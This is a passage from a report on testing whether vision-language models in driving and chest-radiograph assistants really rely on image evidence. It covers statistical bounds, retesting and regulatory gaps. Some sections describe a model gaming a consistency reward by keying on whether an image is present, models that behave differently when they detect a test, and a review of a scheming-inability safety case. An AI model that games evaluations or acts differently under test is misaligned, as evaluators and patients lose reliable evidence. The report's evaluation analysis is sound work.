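The detector caught 95.8% of the hazards and cleared 95.0% of the safe frames. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, was 0.954, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.895 to 0.990. The rates imply 212 frames with a hazard and 60 without, so the detector missed nine hazards and raised three false alarms. Gemma 4 alone, using only the original frames, missed 38 hazards and raised five false alarms.

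This is a strong result that a constant answer can't explain. Always reporting a hazard would have been right on 78% of the frames, but its balanced accuracy would have been only 0.5. The prompt contained no clues about individual frames, so the difference between the detector's "hazard" rates of 95.8% and 5.0% must come from the pictures. In the comparison of "yes" rates described earlier, the gap is 91 points.

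Agreement between votes was useful here because the researchers could check it against labelled frames. When the detector passed two-against-two splits to a conventional controller, the detector decided the remaining 82.4% of frames with a balanced accuracy of 0.973. On the 64.7% of frames where all four votes agreed, balanced accuracy was 0.996.

It still supports only a narrow claim, that these two models, with this prompt and voting rule, can tell close traffic from distant traffic in this simulator's drawings. All the frames came from 12 episodes, and the researchers designed the detector after seeing how the models had failed at steering. To guard against a lucky choice, they repeated the selection 12 times, leaving out a different episode each time. They got the same pair of models and rule every time, with a balanced accuracy of 0.951.

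The result also does not establish which evidence the models used. Frames with a close vehicle may also have had more traffic or come from the blocked-lane scenario, and a model could have learned to treat those cues as signs of danger. An evaluator could easily check this in a simulator by moving only the vehicle ahead from 10 m to 40 m and redrawing the frame, but none of the eight inputs makes this change. The simple program already performs the task perfectly within the simulator, so the VLMs would be worth adding only for real cameras, where nobody has yet tested the detector.

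### From these models to cars on the road

Both programmes mostly used small open models. This alone may not justify dismissing them, because size may not be the main difference. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the carmaker Great Wall Motor, compared ten families of research models built for driving. Several had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and some used a single frame from the front camera.

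Those models differ in that their developers trained them to drive. They output a path for the next few seconds and usually receive the car's speed and a navigation command along with the images. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that blanking the cameras of four such models moved their predicted paths by 2.4 to 3.3 m on average. These models clearly depend on having camera input, but as MiniCPM-V-4.5 illustrates, a blank image alone can't show which part of the scene they use.

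Some driving models produce paths that don't always match the direction they state. When Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move to one side, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases. Not all of the other 84 need be contradictions, because a small move within a lane can end on the other side if the road bends. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases on a different dataset.

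Answers to questions about the road are also a poor substitute for testing how a model drives. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked ten driving models and three general ones which objects in a scene mattered to the car and why. The driving models scored 2 to 34 points lower than general models built on the same language model. Across models, answering well did not correlate significantly with predicting good paths. Whether a model passes the questions of Gangisetty and colleagues therefore might not show whether it drives reasonably.

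Simulated roads also leave out a lot. The top-down drawings in highway-env contain no glare, dirt on the lens or half-hidden pedestrians. Even with real camera images, the ranking of models in clear conditions may not hold in bad ones. When Fu and colleagues added artificial snow, 17 of 55 pairs of models swapped order. None of these studies tested the complete system of a commercial self-driving car, which may combine several cameras with other sensors and separate safety software. The methods could work on such a system, but its developer would have to run them on the actual software rather than rely on the results for Qwen or Gemma.

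## How much evidence a certificate needs

Someone has to decide whether the actual system's results on these tests are good enough. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, divide that decision between a public authority and the evaluator. The authority chooses an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to, which is a judgement about how much harm to tolerate. The evaluator then measures whether the system stays below that rate. Setting the rate first stops the evaluator from choosing one that the results happen to meet.

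### Matching tests to claims

For each of the three claims, the evaluator needs a test that the system would probably fail if the claim were false.

| Claim | Tests that count against it | Access | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image dependence | Ask one fixed question about many images, with and without the finding; swap images between patients | Black-box | Identical inputs sent twice; no clues in the text |
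| Evidence dependence | Remove or add the evidence and check that the answer changes correctly | Black-box, plus an image editor and an expert | The same edit elsewhere in the image; expert review of the edits; real before-and-after pairs |
| Faithful reasoning | Edit the evidence that the explanation cites; edit suspected cues that it omits; alter the written reasoning | Black-box for indirect evidence; white-box to trace how the answer arose | Harmless rewordings of the reasoning; edits to irrelevant details |

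Rewording tests are missing from the table because ignoring the image doesn't make a system fail them.

One changed answer proves image dependence if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, because image dependence requires only that some change of image changes the answer. No number of passes can prove perfect evidence dependence, though one failure refutes it. A useful certificate therefore states a rate, such as a correct change in at least 95% of cases, and the evaluator needs to test enough cases to support that rate.

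### How many cases

If the assistant's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can suggest rates above the true ones for side effects that nobody has observed. The bound is the highest rate that is plausible given the data, not an estimate.

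| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

The last row is the standard for critical aircraft functions such as flight control, given by Levy and Perl as one failure per billion working hours. For ordinary software, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a way to avoid three billion runs. If a proof shows that the program can fail only on a small share w of inputs, and w is below the limit, the evaluator needs no further samples. This isn't an option for the effusion assistant because, according to Levy and Perl, such proofs become intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons.

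Even 30,000 cases would take a radiologist 1,000 hours just to check, at two minutes per edited image. A limit of 5% or 1% is realistic for evidence edits, but 1 in 10,000 probably isn't.

Requiring a perfect score can also fail an assistant that meets the 5% limit. An assistant with a true failure rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 cases without a failure. The evaluator can allow some failures by testing more cases. One failure in 93 cases or five in 208 would still support the 5% limit, and the same assistant would pass the 208-case test 76% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the number of cases before starting, because continuing until the results look good would invalidate the bound.

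A few cases can be enough to tell two explanations apart. Suppose an assistant that relies on drains fails 90% of "drain only" radiographs and one that relies on fluid fails 10%. A single correct answer is then nine times as likely from the assistant that relies on fluid, and two correct answers are 81 times as likely. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same two rates for safety tests of language models. On an ordinary benchmark, an evaluator testing whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or half as often would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get as much evidence as one correct radiograph answer provides. Well-chosen edits are therefore an efficient way to rule out a suspected shortcut, but they don't bound the overall failure rate or rule out a shortcut that nobody suspected.

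### When 300 images are not 300 cases

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent. Three radiographs of the same patient usually aren't, because whatever confuses the assistant in one is likely to be in the others too. If each patient contributes m images and ρ is the correlation between failures within a patient, n images are worth roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 300 images from 100 patients and a correlation of 0.5, that is 150, and a clean result bounds the failure rate at 2% instead of 1%. If the images from each patient always passed or failed together, it would be 100, for a bound of 3%.

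When no case fails, the correlation can't be estimated from the results, because there are no failures to compare. The safest approach is to count patients rather than images, so the edited versions of one patient's radiograph count as one case.

Driving tests have the same problem on a larger scale, because a camera records many nearly identical frames each second. De Curtò and colleagues tested their hazard detector on 272 frames from 12 episodes. With no mistakes, the bound would have been about 1% if all the frames were independent, but 22% if each episode counted as one case. Recording more frames in the same episodes wouldn't have added much evidence.

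A good average can also hide failures on a rare kind of case. If 15 of 300 patients have chest drains and the assistant makes no mistakes, the bound is 1% for the whole sample but 18% for those with drains. An evaluator who cares about such a group should collect more of those patients and report the group separately. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so reporting many groups makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong. For ten groups, replacing 3/n with 5.3/n keeps the chance that any bound is too low at about 5%.

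### The population behind the number

More cases don't help if they come from the wrong population. Suppose the evaluator has shown that the failure rate on upright radiographs is below 1%, and a hospital then uses the assistant in a setting where 10% of patients are lying flat. Nobody has tested those images, so the assistant might fail on all of them. The bound for that hospital is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.9%

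and almost all of it comes from patients who weren't in the test.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) studies the extreme case, in which the failures have a trigger that is rare in the test but common in use. If the trigger appears in one of every 1,000 test images, a test with 300 images has a 74% chance of missing it. If it appears in 20% of images at the hospital, the assistant could pass the test without an error and still fail on one hospital image in five.

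Naming the hospitals in the certificate avoids part of this problem. Four hospitals are a tiny sample of all hospitals, so they provide little evidence about a fifth. But if the claim covers only those four, the evaluator needs only a good sample of patients from each. Even then, the claim can become outdated, for example when one of the hospitals buys a new scanner or starts using the assistant in intensive care.

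### When developers train on the test

A developer who knows how an evaluator measures image use can train the model to score well on that measure. Sadanandan and Behzadan propose something close to this but did not test it. They would reward consistency only when the model's answer differs from the one it gives from the text alone, so that consistency training does not teach it to ignore images.

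Suppose the model answers "yes" to an effusion question without an image. It can collect the full reward by answering "no" whenever an image is present, whatever the image shows:

f(∅, q) = "yes", and f(x, q) = "no" for every radiograph x and every rewording of q

The model's flip rate is zero and every sample falls into the Ideal quadrant, even though the model responds only to whether a picture is present. It says "yes" at the same rate for patients with and without effusions, so comparing the two rates would immediately expose the failure.

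If the test counts "can't tell" as a different answer, a model trained to decline when the image is missing would also earn the full reward, even if it answered "yes" to every radiograph.

A penalty for wrong answers would discourage both tricks. But it would conflict with the reward whenever the text-only guess is correct, because the model could then earn the reward only by giving a wrong answer. If the model always guesses "yes" without an image, and "yes" is the right answer for 81% of the questions, the penalty and the reward would conflict on 81% of them.

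*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* introduces CORAL, a model trained with a reward for answers that change when a similar image replaces the original. An image-swap test of CORAL therefore partly measures whether the training succeeded, so the same score from a model without that training would be better evidence of grounding.

It would be better to reward a model for answering correctly on both images of a matched pair, since a fixed answer gets one of them wrong. Developers should probably train on such pairs. But a model trained this way can learn something specific to the pairs, as MedScope-4B's lack of improvement on unedited colonoscopy frames suggests. Keeping the test images secret wouldn't have revealed this, so an evaluator also needs to withhold one type of test, such as pairs made with a different editing tool or real radiographs from before and after drainage.

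Repeated attempts weaken a test even when the developer never sees it. An assistant with a failure rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-case test. If a developer submits ten versions with that failure rate, each to a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. The evaluator should therefore record every attempt and publish the number of attempts.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that a developer may have tuned a system to pass, and that choosing the decision threshold after the test can make the system look more reliable than it is. For example, if the test counts only missed effusions, the developer can lower the threshold until the assistant nearly always answers "yes". Fixing the threshold before the test and also counting false alarms would prevent this.

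### Retesting after updates

The example certificate covers version 3.1. Version 3.2 might have learned to rely on drains, so the old results don't apply to it. This is especially a problem when a hospital's assistant runs on another company's model, because that company can change the model without telling the hospital.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, proposes rerunning a performance test every night to catch such changes. The hospital could do this cheaply for the effusion assistant by sending it the same 3,000 ordinary radiographs each night and comparing its answers with the previous ones, which requires no new labels. If the assistant normally repeats its answers exactly, even one difference shows that something has changed.

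The nightly check can't show that an updated assistant still relies on fluid. If few of the 3,000 radiographs were "drain only" images, an update could change the answers to such images in general while leaving every answer in the check the same. After any substantial update, the evaluator has to repeat the evidence edits, preferably with patients whose images the developer hasn't used.

### What access an evaluator needs

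Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system behaves without further assumptions, because there are too many possible inputs. Understanding how the system works internally could supply those assumptions, because an auditor could then predict its answers for whole classes of inputs. Their example is a language model that might pander to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal states whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any list of harmless answers.

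The same reasoning applies to drains. If the assistant's hidden states contained no information about them, it couldn't rely on them. But a probe that fails to find the information doesn't show that it's absent.

The reply is that wrong answers, not hidden states, harm patients, so an evaluator should test behaviour on the inputs that matter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors can attribute black-box evidence definitively to the system, while other kinds of evidence are less conclusive. A behavioural test also remains usable when the developer changes the architecture or training. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a test that covers a network's internal activation patterns may not cover the situations that matter for safety.

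Much depends on whether the evaluator can sample those situations. This is largely possible for the effusion assistant at four named hospitals, but not for a self-driving car, because nobody can list everything that might appear on a road. Sampling also fails if the system behaves differently during testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* argues that black-box tests reveal little about a model that can reliably distinguish a test from ordinary use. Traces of editing in the test inputs make that distinction possible, even without any intent to deceive.

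Internal access might expose such a model, but it doesn't yet offer a guarantee either. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that how to scale up thorough analysis of a network's workings is an open problem.

The two sides also have different claims in mind. *Position* (2026), which argues that behavioural tests can't verify the safety claims that governments now want, calls a claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A claim that no input will ever cause a disaster is fragile if it rests on 300 tests, but a claim that the failure rate is below 5% in a defined group of patients may not be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) favours white-box methods but grants that not understanding a model's mechanisms may not be a pressing problem for short-term deployment.

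Black-box access seems to be enough for a limited certificate of image dependence and evidence dependence, provided that the evaluator can choose the images. Other access is most useful for deciding which images to choose. Casper and colleagues call access to information such as training data and documentation "outside-the-box" access. If the training records showed that most patients with effusions also had drains, the evaluator would know to test drains first. A certificate of faithful reasoning would also require internal access. Developers worried about leaks could let auditors run analyses on the company's servers, or work on site, without copying the weights.

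### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in August 2026. The paper isn't guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency will expect. The comment period ended on October 19 and drew more than 500 responses, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

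The paper proposes ten areas for testing before a device reaches patients. Innolitics' summary lists one as robustness, reliability and reproducibility, which covers repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of inputs and long conversations. Other areas include safe escalation, clinical knowledge and performance across groups of patients. None of the ten, as Innolitics lists them, covers whether the device uses an image. The FDA is therefore considering consistency tests for these devices without the image tests that would make the consistency results informative about grounding.

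That gap is smaller than it looks, because ordinary clinical studies already contain a test of image dependence. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a finding for whom the answer is "yes", and specificity is the share of patients without it for whom the answer is "no". The difference D between the two "yes" rates is therefore

D = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For an assistant that ignores the radiograph, the two figures therefore add up to 100%. A regulator who sees both figures for a single fixed question can spot this without removing any images. The regulator can't detect reliance on drains from the same figures, so a specific requirement would add the most if it covered evidence dependence.

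The discussion paper does address some of the other problems. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the underlying model. Innolitics reports that the FDA names contamination of public benchmarks as a concern, suggests retesting modified devices on the same capabilities, and asks how to handle changes made by the underlying model's developer. The FDA's final 2025 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, lets a manufacturer describe planned updates and their tests in advance. Such a plan would be a natural place to commit to repeating the evidence edits.

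The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, partly because it would save manufacturers money. Monitoring would reveal changes in the patients or the model. Whether it would also reveal poor grounding depends on what the hospital monitors, because accuracy could stay high for years while an assistant relied on drains.

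According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, high-risk AI systems in the European Union must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market and again after a substantial modification. The provider or an outside body carries it out, depending on the case. Levy and Perl report that the EU AI Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk and provides no technical method for checking one. If so, the Act does not prescribe a test of image use.

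Levy and Perl's own solution wouldn't fill this gap. Their method makes many small random changes to an input and estimates how often they cause a misclassification. It needs no access to the model's internals and came within 1% of exact calculations on small networks of about 300 neurons. But it is a consistency test, so an assistant that always answers "yes" would pass it.

Two standards are especially relevant to driving. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or perception isn't good enough for the situation, as when a VLM overlooks a pedestrian. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument that a self-driving product is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Both focus more on hazards and arguments than on particular tests of a model, so neither is likely to explicitly require a manufacturer to blank or edit camera images. But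 a manufacturer whose argument depends on a VLM seeing the road would still need evidence that it does.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) compares ways to reduce the testing that automated driving requires. These include sequential testing, which lets an evaluator stop early under rules fixed in advance, and testing in selected scenarios. The paper rates each method partly on the threats to its validity, since reducing the amount of testing usually requires more assumptions.

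### Arguing against the certificate

How far a safety case, also called an assurance case, can be trusted depends on the objections it has survived. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers raised objections by writing three "counter-cases", arguments that would each undermine the developer's conclusion if strong enough. They found that the safety case didn't yet justify the strong form of that conclusion. One difficulty was that the developer had never defined a key term, so nobody could independently check whether the tests covered it.

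A reviewer might argue that the effusion assistant relies on drains, that it responds to traces of editing, or that the test patients differ from those at the hospitals. The evaluator can answer these objections with the "drain only" images, the control edits and the sampling records, respectively. A reviewer could also ask what counts as a correct change. If the assistant missed the effusion in the original image, it answers "no" both before and after the edit, so the evaluator has to decide in advance how to treat such cases.

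### A worked example

The following results are invented. The evaluator sets a failure limit of 5%, uses one radiograph per patient, and tests the edits only on effusions that the assistant reported. A radiologist rejected 20 of the 320 images with the fluid removed.

| Test | Patients | Result | 95% bound or margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question, with and without effusion | 200 + 200 | "Yes" to 93% and 7% | Difference of 86 points, ± 5 |
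| Question reworded once | 300 | 9 answers changed | At most 5.2% |
| Fluid removed | 300 | 8 wrongly stayed "yes" | At most 4.8% |
| Same edit elsewhere | 300 | 3 wrongly became "no" | At most 2.6% |
| Fluid removed, drain still present | 60 of the 300 | 7 wrongly stayed "yes" | At most 21% |
| Fluid removed, no drain | 240 of the 300 | 1 wrongly stayed "yes" | At most 2.0% |
| Real films after drainage, tube still in place | 40 others | 6 wrongly stayed "yes" | At most 27% |

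The assistant clearly depends on the image, and the control edits show that it rarely changes its answer in response to editing alone. It also narrowly meets the 5% limit for removed fluid; a ninth failure would have raised the bound to 5.2%.

But seven of the eight failures were in patients with drains, who made up a fifth of the sample. On a ward where 60% of these cases had drains, the same assistant would fail about 7% of the time, and the certificate would be wrong. The real films suggest the same weakness. In all seven failures with drains, the assistant's explanation also cited a blunted angle, even though the editor had already restored it, so the evaluator has no basis for certifying its reasoning.

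The evaluator had planned to report patients with and without drains separately, so a narrower certificate doesn't require a new test. Allowing for the two comparisons raises the bound for patients without drains from 2.0% to 2.3%, still well under the limit. The certificate could read: "When version 3.1, asked this question in these words, reports a pleural effusion on an upright frontal chest radiograph of an adult without a chest drain at one of these four hospitals, it correctly changes its answer in at least 95% of cases after the visible signs of fluid are removed. This certificate does not cover patients with drains or the assistant's explanations."
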